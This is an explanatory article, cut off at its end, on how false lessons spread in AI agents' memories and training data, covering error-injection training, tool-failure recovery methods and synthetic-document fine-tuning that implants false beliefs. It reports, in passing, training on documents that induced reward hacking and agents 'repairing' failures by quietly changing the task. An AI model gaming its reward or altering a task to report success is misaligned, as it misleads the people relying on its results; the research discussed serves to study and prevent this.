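Suppose an issue tracker has no size limit, but an agent's memory contains the rule "Do not upload files over 25 MB". The agent compresses every large PDF, and every upload succeeds. A model reviews these runs, in which compression always works, and writes a new rule, "Compress large PDFs before uploading them". If a developer deletes the first rule, the second one stays. The trajectories also stay, and a model could use them to write the rule a third time. The new rule also looks better supported than the original, because it comes from many successful runs instead of one failure.

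The paper splits the chance of this happening in a single round into three factors:

P(a bad rule with a bad ancestor enters memory) = q × α × η

q is the chance that the model writing the new rule reads a run in which the agent had a bad rule in its prompt. α is the chance that the new rule is then also bad, and η is the chance that the system stores it. With made-up values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, their product is 12%. A check on new rules that lowered η to 0.1 would reduce the product to 1.5%. The formula covers only one round, and the researchers stress that α is not a growth rate, so α cannot be used to predict whether bad rules will accumulate.

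*StateWise* (2026) tested agents on 150 cases with one memory record either correct, corrupted or missing. Agents with the corrupted record completed less of the task and took more unsafe actions. Removing the record reduced the harm but left the agents without information they needed.

#### Keeping or discarding the advice

As a remedy, *More Memory, Worse Agents* proposes Anti-Persistence, a system that stores trajectories and their outcomes but not the lessons drawn from them. When a new task arrives, the system retrieves similar runs and chooses whether to show them directly or have a model write advice based on them. It discards the advice after the task. The paper compares this system with a version that stored the advice for later tasks. The last column below adds the paper's results for ReAct, an agent with no memory of earlier tasks.

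| Model and benchmark | Advice discarded | Advice stored | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% | 29.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% | 36.0% |

Llama-4-Scout lost almost all the benefit when the advice was stored, while Qwen3-Coder-Next kept most of it. Llama may write worse advice or be worse at ignoring advice that does not apply, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two. It also does not show that the stored advice was false, because good advice for one task can distract an agent working on another.

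In an appendix, the researchers looked for more direct evidence that errors reproduce. They flagged a stored rule if agents' success rate was at least 5 percentage points lower when they retrieved it than when they did not. In most of the six settings they checked, rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves. The largest difference was 55 percentage points, for Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld.

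This is weak evidence that the errors were inherited. Agents will fail more often when they retrieve rules that come up mainly on hard tasks, even if the rules are correct. Rules drawn from those runs will tend to come up on hard tasks too. The researchers acknowledge this problem. They also do not report how many rules were in each group.

#### A direct test of false rules

Another appendix comes closer to testing invented lessons. GPT-5.5 wrote matching pairs of rules for AppWorld tasks, one with a correct procedure and one with an incorrect procedure. Qwen3-Coder-Next then attempted the same 30 tasks with each set and without any rules. It succeeded on 23% with no rules, 40% with the correct rules and 20% with the incorrect ones.

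With the false rules, the agent completed about one task fewer than with no rules, which is too small a difference to mean much. It completed about six fewer than with the correct rules. Filling memory with unchecked advice may therefore hurt performance more by leaving out good advice than by misleading the agent. But the test measured only the immediate effect of the rules, with no later rounds in which errors could spread.

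Checking rules before storing them had mixed results. On WebShop, having GPT-5.5 review each new rule before it entered a rules-only memory raised the success rate from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding a fixed set of these approved rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%. Even rules that pass a review can be worse than advice written for the task at hand.

#### The case for keeping lessons

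The title *More Memory, Worse Agents* makes the findings sound worse than they are. Across three models and three benchmarks, Reflexion, which relies on written reflections, did better than the agent without memory in all nine settings, though by only 0.3 percentage points in one. A memory of only written rules also beat no memory in all nine, averaging 49.0% compared with 40.6%.

Raw trajectories worked better still, at 53.5%, and Anti-Persistence averaged 59.9%. These results support going back to the original runs, but they do not show that written lessons are usually harmful. The effect can vary widely between models. On ALFWorld, ExpeL's shared rules lowered Llama-4-Scout's success rate from 29.3% to 7.2% and raised Qwen3-Coder-Next's from 70.4% to 88.0%.

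### Why false prohibitions last

An agent discovers a false lesson much sooner when the lesson recommends an action than when it forbids one. The agent tries a recommended action and sees it fail, but it avoids a forbidden one and so stops collecting the evidence that would disprove the lesson.

A simple calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose an action works with probability s, but a rule forbids it and the agent obeys that rule with probability o. The agent sees the action succeed only when it both disobeys the rule and gets a good result, so the average number of tasks until the first contrary success is:

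1 ÷ [(1 − o) × s]

Take an action that succeeds 80% of the time.

| How often the agent obeys | Average tasks until the first contrary success | Chance of none in 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 25 | 13% |
| 99% | 125 | 67% |

Only tasks where the forbidden action would be useful count towards these totals. An agent that uploads a large file once a week would take more than two years to reach 125 such tasks.

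Now suppose a rule recommends an action that fails 80% of the time, and the agent follows it 95% of the time. On average, the first failure comes after about 1.3 tasks (1 ÷ (0.95 × 0.8)). The agent might still blame something else for the failure, but it has some evidence that the rule is wrong.

The more reliably an agent follows its memory, the longer a false prohibition lasts. An agent that sometimes ignores its notes will discover errors in them sooner, though it will also make more mistakes when the notes are right.

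One success after disobeying a rule may not be enough to remove it. ExpeL, for example, drops a rule only when its score falls to zero. Suppose an agent obeys a rule in 95% of tasks, and a model upvotes the rule after one in ten of those tasks. Over 25 tasks, the rule would gain about 2.4 points from upvotes and lose one when the agent disobeys it and succeeds. Its score would rise, even though the only direct test of the rule had contradicted it.

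#### The hot stove effect

Researchers who study human learning call this pattern the hot stove effect. People avoid things that have gone badly, so they rarely discover that a bad first impression was wrong. Denrell (2024) proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains even when people keep trying an option that went badly, only less often.

In one of Denrell's examples, a learner takes two samples from a distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The learner takes ten more samples if the first two average above zero, but only one more if they average below zero. The final estimate is the average of all the results, weighted equally. Its expected value is still −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up with a negative estimate, because one new result dilutes a bad start less than ten dilute a good one.

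The bias disappears as the number of samples grows, but an agent with a strict prohibition may collect almost none. Although Denrell's proofs concern numerical estimates and not language models, the reasoning applies whenever rating an action poorly makes a learner try it less.

#### A rock that could not be placed

*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) records a real case. Agents running Claude Opus 4.7 spent 30 hours on a simulated island with no assigned goal. The system cleared each agent's context every hour but kept each agent's memory files.

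One agent had recorded as a fact that it could not place a certain rock. It later happened to try again at a greater height and succeeded. The agent then built a stack on top of the rock and discovered that throwing the rock made new blocks appear, which it wrote "fundamentally changes what is buildable". The false note had come from the agent's own experience, and it had discouraged the agent from exploring the most useful object on the island.

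The agents rarely deleted anything they had written to their memory files. When Cloos and colleagues removed a false belief from one agent's memory, it performed better on a later test. Removing true notes about a technique made agents worse at tasks that needed it, so these files did influence what the agents did.

#### When prohibitions fade or should stay

Some false restrictions don't last. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) planted errors in the memories of two small models during long conversations. Errors about constraints generally faded faster or fluctuated more than some other kinds. Errors about preferences lasted longest in one model, and errors about plans in the other. These results may differ from the calculation because a user can restate a constraint during a conversation, while an agent working alone with a tool has nobody to correct it.

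Some prohibitions should also remain untested in normal use. If a rule forbids deleting a production database, the harm from one wrong attempt far outweighs the benefit of learning that the rule was too cautious. For lower-risk rules, it would help to know what evidence led to the prohibition, which is the idea behind *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026).

### Vivid stories and general guidance

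An agent's memory often contains good advice alongside bad. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that the good advice often does not outweigh the bad.

Nine models received a mixture of correct and misleading memories, then gave advice on subjects such as health and money or carried out tasks with tools. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the memories, which were not based on real events. GPT-5.2 and human reviewers checked that each memory was correct or misleading as intended. GPT-5.2 also judged whether each response showed the risky behaviour.

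Xie and colleagues noticed in the responses that models sometimes gave more weight to a vivid personal story than to general guidance. For example, a memory that coffee had relieved somebody's migraine could lead a model to recommend coffee and play down medical cautions. Models also repeated people's explanations as if they were general rules. Given a memory that an older person had exercised without injury because of a youthful mindset, a model might repeat that explanation and overlook the person's physical condition and medical history.

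An invented failure record resembles these stories because it describes one event in detail and gives a plausible-sounding cause. "An agent uploaded a 40 MB PDF and lost the signed contract" is more striking than a line in the documentation saying the tracker keeps every attachment. If models weigh agent memories in the same way, they could follow the invented record instead of the documentation. However, Xie and colleagues did not count how often stories outweighed guidance or compare the same advice written in both forms.

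The overall effect of memory depended heavily on the type of task. The table shows how often three of the models gave a risky response in the first round.

| Model | Questions, no memory | Questions, with memory | Tool tasks, no memory | Tool tasks, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 50.5% | 85.2% | 78.3% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 42.6% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 78.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.3% | 67.0% | Not reported | 74.7% |

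The misleading memories made risky responses far more common when models answered questions, but they made almost no difference to the two Qwen models on tool tasks, where both already behaved unsafely most of the time. A high failure rate with a contaminated memory therefore does not by itself show that the memory caused the failures. The researchers also made the memories misleading deliberately, so the figures do not show how often ordinary mistakes in memory would have this effect.

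Xie and colleagues ran three rounds, adding each response to memory before the next. Without feedback, the average share of risky responses across all nine models was 75.9%, 75.2% and 80.1%, with no clear worsening from round to round. When they added a simulated user who approved of risky shortcuts and complained about cautious answers, the share rose over the three rounds from 71.6% to 84.9% and then 87.8%. Real users could give similar feedback without meaning any harm. For example, someone whose headache went away after a cup of coffee could reasonably say that the advice worked.

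## Training a model to repair errors it did not make

Developers can also train a model on accounts of failure, usually so that the agent will notice and repair mistakes without a reminder in its prompt. An easy way to produce training examples is to insert mistakes into correct work. The model then practises on errors it did not make, which may or may not teach it to repair its own.

This kind of training has worked in self-driving research. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, describe a driving model trained only on correct driving. On a real car, it gradually drifted until it straddled the lane boundary, because it had learned little about getting back. Its developers fixed this by randomly shifting the camera's position during training and teaching the model to steer back. Wu and colleagues tried the same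 approach with written reasoning.

### How error injection works

The recipe starts with a worked solution in which every step is correct. Just before one of the steps, a program inserts a wrong version of that step, followed by the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake". In one example, the model has to multiply 1234 by 5678. It multiplies 1234 by each digit of 5678 and adds up the results, and the program inserts an error into the first addition.

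| Text in the training example | Does the model learn to write it? |
|---|---|
| Add 9872 + 86380 to get 106252. | No |
| Ah! I made a mistake. | Yes |
| Add 9872 + 86380 to get 96252. | Yes |

The error is a false carry. In the ten-thousands column, 8 plus a carried 1 makes 9, but the program treated it as 10. After the correction, the solution continues to the right answer, 7,006,652.

Ordinary fine-tuning would teach the model to write the wrong step as well. To prevent this, the researchers leave that step out of the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce:

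loss = −Σ mₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token (a word or part of a word) at position t. The mask mₜ is 0 for tokens in the wrong step and 1 for the rest of the solution. The wrong step stays in the model's input, so the model can still learn what a mistake looks like. *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking* (2025) applies the same kind of mask to wrong steps in agents' trajectories.

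Wu and colleagues trained three small models, Qwen2.5-Math (1.5 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (1 billion) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion), to multiply four-digit numbers and solve 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. One version of each model was trained only on correct solutions, and the other on a set in which 20% of the solutions contained one to four injected errors.

### Injected errors and natural errors

To make the multiplication errors realistic, the researchers studied the mistakes of models trained on correct solutions, then wrote a program that produced six similar kinds of error, such as false carries and single wrong digits. They tested the program on 100 solutions from each model that contained a natural mistake, generating 10,000 errors at the step where the mistake occurred. These included the exact natural mistake in 95.3% of cases for Qwen, 99.0% for Gemma and 96.0% for Llama.

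They then cut solutions off right after the first mistake and had the models that were trained on injected errors continue from there. A model counted as recognising the mistake if it flagged one in the next step, and as correcting it if the step after that was right.

| Model and task | Injected errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
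| Qwen, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Even in the best case, recognising an error often did not lead to correcting it. Qwen corrected 99% of injected multiplication errors but only 40% of natural ones. In a quarter of its failures on natural errors, it repeated the error. Giving the recognition and correction steps more weight in training made little difference.

The natural errors came from the version of each model trained only on correct solutions. The models were therefore trying to correct a closely related model's mistakes, and their own mistakes after training could have been somewhat different.

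Training on injected errors raised multiplication accuracy by less than five percentage points. Sudoku accuracy rose by about 10 points for Qwen and Llama, but not at all for Gemma. Qwen recognised so few natural errors that better correction may not be the main reason for its Sudoku gain.

#### Why coverage was not enough

The 95% coverage figure comes from 10,000 tries at the same step, where an error that the program produces once in 1,000 tries would almost certainly appear. During training, the model rarely sees the same step twice, since there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers. The figure therefore doesn't mean that the model practised on almost all of its own mistakes. The model has to learn from examples of similar errors in other problems.

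Wu and colleagues also measured how often the program produced the exact natural error. It had a more than 15% chance of doing so for about 70% of Qwen's errors and 30% of Gemma's. Qwen was much better than Gemma at recognising natural multiplication errors, which fits the idea that a closer match helps. But Qwen is also a specialised mathematics model, and two models are too few to separate the explanations.

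The position of the errors is probably just as important. The program chose steps at random, whereas a model makes mistakes on steps that are difficult for it. At a random step, the model can usually calculate the right answer, so the injected number differs from its own result. When the model makes a natural mistake, its own calculation produced the wrong number, and checking it in the same way may produce that number again. The repeated errors are consistent with this explanation. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model may learn to calculate and to check separately, without learning to use the check to change its answer.

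The same problem could affect an agent that uses an issue tracker. Suppose a developer takes a correct run and inserts an upload to the wrong ticket. The agent can spot this error easily because the right ticket number is in its instructions. But if the agent wrongly believes that a new upload replaces the old file, a call based on that belief will look correct to it. Practice with wrong ticket numbers would not teach it to question the belief.

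Wu and colleagues also tried using language models to write more realistic errors, which is the part of the study closest to invented failures. In early experiments, the models often wrote that they were making a mistake, or produced errors that looked unnatural. This worked less well than using a program, though more careful prompts might have helped.

#### What the small experiment leaves open

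The coverage test used only multiplication, so unrealistic practice errors could explain some of the drop in Sudoku, which was the largest. The models were also tiny by current standards, and a larger model might learn a more general way of checking its work. Wu and colleagues argue that their results help explain the success of reinforcement learning, but they did not train a version with it for comparison.

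However, the experiment was unusually favourable to error injection because the program made each correction by restoring the original step, so the correction was always right. An invented failure record can contain both an unrealistic error and a wrong repair.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, reports a more encouraging result with a larger model. Tsui placed the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. For example, a model that accepts "1 + 1 = 3" in its own answer may correct the same statement when it comes from a user. The size of this "blind spot" is:

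blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models that do not write out long reasoning before answering. Tsui then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning from a dataset rich in corrections, and the blind spot fell from 83–97% to 9–35% across three sets of problems. The improvement carried over to mathematics problems even though more than 98% of the examples were about other subjects, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of checking.

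The model may have needed little more than a cue to correct errors. Adding the word "Wait" after the error, without any training, reduced the average blind spot across the 14 models by 89.3%.

This does not contradict Wu and colleagues, because none of the test errors came from the fine-tuned model itself. In a separate test, Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and presented them as a user's, and the models caught only 4.3–10.8%. They may not have known enough to catch the rest. A habit of checking helps a model that knows the right answer, but can do little to correct a mistaken belief.

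### Practising on tool failures

Unlike a wrong sum, a tool failure such as a timeout or a rejected call usually produces a message from outside the agent. This may make it more like the errors in Tsui's user messages. The agent does not have to discover the failure alone, so it mainly has to learn what to do next. Papers on three systems report gains from this kind of practice, but the systems differ in how much of it involves working tools.

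#### PALADIN: recoveries written by GPT-5

Vuddanti and colleagues built PALADIN's training data from tasks in ToolBench, an existing benchmark. In the main text, they describe cutting trajectories off at the first error and having GPT-5 write the rest, but in an appendix they write that they discarded the original runs and kept the tasks and tool descriptions. In both versions, a simulator responded to GPT-5's attempted repairs, and the paper gives no evidence that any of the more than 50,000 trajectories contains a repair that worked on a real service.

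The printed example looks fabricated. In it, an Instagram tool returns a post with the ID 1234567890, and the step marked "Recovery:" follows a response with an empty error field. If the full dataset has many examples like this, the model is learning to announce recoveries when nothing has failed.

PALADIN also has a dictionary of more than 55 failures and repairs, which the agent consults when a tool fails. Much of its advice is sound, because common web errors have standard meanings. For instance, an agent should stop if it lacks permission and wait before retrying if a server is overloaded. But some longer entries tell the agent to contact support or synchronise the system clock, and then give scripted responses like the proxy message mentioned earlier. An agent without tools for these actions could learn to expect that describing them will work.

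The reported gains are large. The table shows how often agents recovered from failures in PALADIN's own test.

| Model | No extra training | Trained on successes only | PALADIN without the dictionary | Full PALADIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8% | 32.8% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 37.7% | 33.5% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 51.4% | 81.2% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8% | 49.2% | 48.6% | 79.8% |

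Training on written recoveries helped three of the four models far more than training on successes alone, but it made no difference for Llama without the dictionary. A comparison agent that did not train on PALADIN's recoveries but could choose from a list of prepared ones recovered 63.4–89.9% of the time, outperforming PALADIN without its dictionary for every model. Access to good advice during the task may therefore matter more than training on it.

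All these scores come from a test in which GPT-5 both simulated the tools and graded the results, using guidelines that listed the expected recoveries. This gives an advantage to an agent trained on GPT-5's recoveries. The paper also reports results for unfamiliar errors, but all four models' recovery rates match those in the main test to within rounding, so it is unclear whether there was a separate test.

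#### Fission-GRPO: the agent's own failed calls

Error-correction examples can also go out of date as a model improves and makes different mistakes. *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by collecting the model's failed calls during training. The method builds on GRPO, the reinforcement learning method from the OfficeBench experiment. When an attempt fails, the system adds an error message and has the model try several ways to recover from there. It uses the most recent failures first, so the practice stays close to the mistakes the model currently makes.

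The model makes the errors itself, but most of the messages it gets in response do not come from real tools. If a call is badly formatted, ordinary code writes the message. If the format is right but the content is wrong, a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B model invents a response by comparing the failed call with a reference call that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote and two other models approved.

No tool confirms the repair during training. The reward depends on whether the new call matches the reference, and the part that measures correctness is:

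R = ½ × (1 if the function is right, otherwise 0) + ½ × (average overlap of the arguments)

The overlap is a score from 0 to 1 for how many tokens the two arguments share. The system treats any call with R below 1 as a failure. Suppose the reference creates a ticket titled "Printer broken", and the agent titles it "Printer not working". If each word counts as one token, the overlap is 0.4 and R is 0.7. A real tracker would accept either title, but the simulator would have to make up a reason for rejecting the agent's, so the method can turn a good call into an invented failure.

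Zhang and colleagues tested the trained models in benchmark environments that did not use this simulator. On a multi-turn version of BFCL, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 46.75% overall with their method, compared with 42.75% with ordinary GRPO. The rate of recovery after an error rose by 5.7 percentage points. The method also did better than GRPO when both used the same number of training updates.

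To measure how much the messages contributed, the team replaced them with one generic instruction to check the format, function name and parameters.

| Model | Ordinary GRPO | Generic message | Simulated message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 17.12% | 17.75% | 20.38% |
| Qwen3 4B | 36.38% | 37.25% | 40.87% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.75% | 44.00% | 46.75% |

Training each model on its own errors with a generic message improved it by only 0.6 to 1.3 points. Specific messages added another 2.6 to 3.6 points, so most of the gain came from the content of the simulator's messages. These results support using a model's own errors less strongly than the method's description suggests.

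The messages may also have revealed too much about the correct call. Two people judged 96 of 100 sampled messages to be free of leaks from the reference call, but the paper's own example of an acceptable message, "parameter status expects value OPEN", names the correct value. Some real tools are this helpful, but many are not. The benchmark gains show that the practice was still useful, but they don't show that the messages were realistic.

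#### Bench2Robust: controlling whether recovery is possible

Randomly injected failures can reward bad habits, because an agent that always repeats a failed call will seem to recover well if most failures disappear on the second try. In *BENCH2ROBUST*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) avoid this by deciding in advance what kind of recovery each task allows. In some tasks, the original tool still works and retrying can succeed. In others, one tool stays blocked and the agent has to switch to an alternative. In the rest, every route is blocked and the agent should stop and ask for help.

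The system also injects temporary faults into tools that are not blocked, including obvious ones such as timeouts and silent ones such as outdated data in an otherwise normal response. The faults are artificial, but calls that go through run in the benchmark's own software. Its checker determines whether the agent completed the task, so a made-up repair cannot succeed just by sounding right.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train two Qwen3 models, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. They also gave the agents a memory containing rules for recovery, a list of alternative tools, and estimates of how often tasks had succeeded after each kind of error. The table shows completion rates on 402 new shopping-service tasks, with only the benchmark's original tools available.

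| Version | 4B, no faults | 4B, with faults | 8B, with faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.3% | 20.1% | 33.3% |
| Memory only | 65.3% | 36.9% | 39.3% |
| Training only | 64.5% | 26.4% | 37.4% |
| Training and memory | 63.9% | 40.8% | 41.4% |

Training helped even when the researchers removed the memory, and it did not noticeably reduce performance when tools worked normally. But the memory helped more than the training, as PALADIN's dictionary did. One reason is that during the test, the system updated the memory's estimates after each task using the checker's verdict, which would not be available in most real work.

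The memory also worked better for some faults than for others. It raised completion by 20 points in tasks with timeouts, but lowered it by 4.6 points when tools returned false facts. Training made up for this, adding 10.5 points in the false-fact tasks. These comparisons are between groups of tasks, so they do not show why the two methods differed.

The gains were smaller outside the shopping tasks. Without a memory for the new setting, training raised completion by 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 points on BFCL. Each model was trained only once, so another run could give different results.

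The experiment cannot show that agents learned when to stop. The benchmark gives no credit for stopping when a task is impossible, and Chen and colleagues did not add a reward for it because they feared agents would give up too early. This gap is significant because an agent that keeps going can do harm, like the one that renamed a payment card.

#### Comparing the methods

| Method | Source of the error | Source of the response to the repair | What confirms the repair in training |
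|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | A program, imitating models' mistakes | No tool involved | The original correct step |
| PALADIN | Injected tool faults | A simulator | No real tool |
| Fission-GRPO | The model's own failed calls | No response; the system scores the call | A match with a model-written reference |
| Bench2Robust | Injected tool faults | The benchmark's software | The benchmark's checker |

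No experiment compares these methods on the same tasks, so they can't be reliably ranked by the size of their gains. PALADIN reports the largest gains but has the weakest test. Fission-GRPO has a better test than one would expect from its training signal, and Bench2Robust uses working software for both training and testing.

PALADIN and Bench2Robust both inject faults, but PALADIN teaches a model to copy GPT-5's recovery, while Bench2Robust lets the agent choose its own next action and see what follows, including when it makes a second mistake. For failures that start in the tool, this difference may matter more than whether the initial fault was real.

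### When false text becomes a belief

Training on invented failures can also teach a model false facts about its tools. The best evidence on how this happens comes from work on fabricated documents unrelated to failure. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training on such documents makes a model use a false claim as if it were true.

Slocum and colleagues began with a detailed description of a world in which a false claim was true. A model used this description to write many kinds of documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They did this for 24 false claims, which ranged from believable recent events to obvious errors in physics.

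One false claim was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model about the temperature directly and also gave it tasks where it mattered indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The trained models generally used the false claims in such tasks, except some of the most obviously false ones.

Most of the beliefs also survived direct challenges. Telling the models that they had recently been trained on something false and should answer from common sense only slightly reduced the share of false answers. In a similar experiment with Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning had a negligible effect, and the model changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

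False claims in a prompt were easier to correct. Models often used them in tasks but frequently abandoned them when a second model argued against them. If the same is true of agents, a false lesson will be harder to correct once training has put it into the weights than while it is only in memory.

#### Labelling the text as false

Slocum and colleagues added different warnings to their documents and training chats to test whether marking invented records as synthetic would avoid the problem.

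| Warning or instruction | Plausible false claims | Obviously false claims |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that the document is false | Little or no effect | Weaker belief |
| The same, plus a list of the false parts | Little or no effect | Weaker belief |
| An instruction to pretend, in a document | Partly reduced belief | Prevented belief |
| An instruction to pretend, in a chat | Prevented belief | Prevented belief |

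When the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily found the warning label and recognised that the text was false. Yet training on the documents still led them to treat plausible claims as true. Warnings in chats also failed to prevent this unless they included an instruction to pretend.

Slocum and colleagues hypothesize that pretending works because training then changes how the model plays a role but not how it normally answers. If they are right, an agent trained to treat failure records as fiction may not use their lessons during ordinary work, which would defeat the purpose of training on them.

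#### How far this applies to invented failures

An invented claim about a tool could be especially easy to implant in a model. The model's training data contains strong evidence against an inverse cube law of gravity, but it may contain nothing that contradicts a false 25 MB upload limit for a company's private issue tracker.

The error mask offers little protection against invented failures. It can stop the model from learning to write the failed upload call, but the next step might be "The tracker rejects files over 25 MB, so I will compress the PDF". The model does learn to write that sentence, because it is part of the correction. If the limit is invented, the model learns a false fact from what looks like an example of a repair.

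The main reason for caution in applying the result is that it depended on repetition. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 varied documents to support a single claim, and beliefs were weaker with 8,000. A collection of invented failures might mention the 25 MB limit once and contradict it elsewhere. The collection would be more dangerous if it repeated one misunderstanding about the tracker in hundreds of otherwise different stories.

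Stories about failure may also affect how a model behaves. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed, but did not demonstrate, Claude's tendency to exploit flaws in how a task is scored. This training could make a model exploit such flaws more or less often. The researchers describe the work as preliminary. If the effect extends to tool use, thousands of stories in which agents keep resending a failed upload could make an agent more likely to do the same, even if every story ends with the right repair.

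## Checks before a failure record is used

A false claim about a tool is easiest to remove before it enters an agent's memory or a model's training data. Each of the four parts of a failure record needs its own check. The table lists the checks roughly in order of how much work they take.

| Part | Question | What the check takes |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Do the tool and the starting state exist? | A comparison with the tool's definition and data |
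| Error | Does the error occur in that situation? | Several runs in a test copy of the tool |
| Cause | Does the error disappear when only the alleged cause changes? | Matched runs with and without the cause |
| Repair | Does the repair complete the task within the task's constraints? | Runs from the failed state, and a judgement of the result |

The repair comes last, even though trying it once often takes less work than testing a cause. This is because the right repair depends on the cause, and because someone has to decide whether the result is acceptable.

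Running the cheap checks first saves a lot of work. If c₁ to c₄ are the costs of the four checks and p₁ to p₃ are the shares of records that survive the first three, then:

average cost per record = c₁ + p₁c₂ + p₁p₂c₃ + p₁p₂p₃c₄

Suppose four checks run in order, taking 0.01, 1, 20 and 10 minutes of computing per record, and each rejects half the records that reach it. Checking then takes an average of about 7 minutes per record, compared with 31 minutes if every record goes through every check.

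Developers of synthetic training data already work in this order. The system in *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) first rejects command-line tasks that lack a required file, nearly copy an existing task or reveal the hidden tests. It then runs a reference solution to each remaining task in a fresh sandbox. If the solution fails, the system may make a few repairs, and it discards the task if it still fails. *Unlocking Implicit Experience* (2026) describes a check that takes even less computation, in which fixed rules confirm that each tool call uses a real function with the right argument names and types. These rules catch calls to functions that don't exist, but not false claims about what a real function does.

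### One invented record, checked part by part

Suppose a model has invented a failure for the issue tracker in the earlier examples, and a developer has a test copy of the tracker. The results below are also made up.

In the record, an agent has to attach a 40 MB signed contract to a draft ticket. The tracker rejects files over 25 MB, so it returns "upload failed: file too large". The agent should compress the PDF and try again.

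**Situation.** The tracker has an upload function, but its tickets can only be open or closed. Nothing else in the record depends on the ticket being a draft, so the developer changes "draft" to "open" and continues. If the alleged cause had been that drafts do not accept attachments, the developer would have rejected the record at this check.

**Error.** The developer uploads a 40 MB PDF to an open ticket 20 times. Every upload fails with only the message "upload failed". The developer corrects the message in the record, because an agent looking for "file too large" could miss the real error.

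**Cause.** The developer makes test PDFs that differ only in size. Files of 24 MB and 12 MB fail every time, and files of 9 MB always succeed. With further tests, the developer finds that the limit is 10 MB. Comparing only the 40 MB file with a 5 MB file could not have distinguished this from a 25 MB limit, because the larger file would fail and the smaller one would succeed under either limit.

**Repair.** Heavy compression reduces the contract to 8 MB, and the upload succeeds. But compression invalidates the PDF's digital signature, and the task was to attach the signed contract. This repair gets a success message by changing the task, as the agent did when it renamed a payment card. The developer instead puts the original in the company's file store and links to it from the ticket. The link works and the file is unchanged, but whoever set the task still has to agree to accept a link instead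 of an attachment.

| Part | Invented record | Record after the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | A 40 MB signed contract and a draft ticket | A 40 MB signed contract and an open ticket |
| Error | "Upload failed: file too large" | "Upload failed", with no reason given |
| Cause | A 25 MB limit | A 10 MB limit |
| Repair | Compress the PDF | Link to the original, and leave signed files unchanged |

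All four parts were wrong, but the record was still useful because it led the developer to test large uploads.

#### When to reject a record and when to keep it as a hypothesis

If the 40 MB file had uploaded successfully all 20 times, the developer could have rejected the record, because a fixed 25 MB limit would have stopped every attempt. Occasional faults are harder to rule out. If a fault occurs with probability p on each attempt, the chance of not seeing it in n attempts is:

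(1 − p)ⁿ

If a server drops 5% of uploads, 20 attempts would all succeed 36% of the time. The developer would need 59 attempts to bring that chance below 5%.

Some failures are also impractical to reproduce. The developer may have no test copy of the system, or the error may occur only under heavy traffic. The record of such a failure can stay on a separate list of untested hypotheses, with a note of what would confirm it. It should not become a rule like "never upload files over 25 MB", since an agent that obeys a false prohibition rarely finds out that it is false. The developer could still tell the agent to check after each upload that the attachment is present, because this check does little harm if the hypothesis is wrong.

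It is safer to leave untested records out of training data, because marking them as hypotheses is not enough. Slocum and colleagues found that models came to treat plausible claims as true even when the documents containing them carried warnings.

### Starting from observed failures

Fewer records should fail these checks if the model starts from a real failure. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (Yuan and Qian, 2026) describes Forge, a system that works this way. When an agent does badly on a task, a language model reads the run and the feedback, then assigns the failure to a "failure mode". Each failure mode is a general description, but unlike ExpeL's rules, it is stored with the runs that support it, so a later reader can check the evidence.

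In one AppWorld run, an agent had to follow every classical artist on Spotify with at least 16 followers. It followed five and missed a sixth because it read only the first page of results. Another agent accepted only two of ten payment requests on Venmo for the same reason. Forge filed both failures under "incomplete paginated search", which describes the mistake without mentioning either app.

Forge then writes new tasks around each failure mode. In one case, an agent had to name the actor who played Marty McFly and co-hosted a particular Emmy ceremony. It answered "Michael J. Fox", but the benchmark's answer was "Michael Andrew Fox". Forge wrote four variations of this task.

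| Purpose | What the new question asks for | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the same correction elsewhere | The full name of the actor who played Agent J in *Men in Black* | Willard Carroll Smith II |
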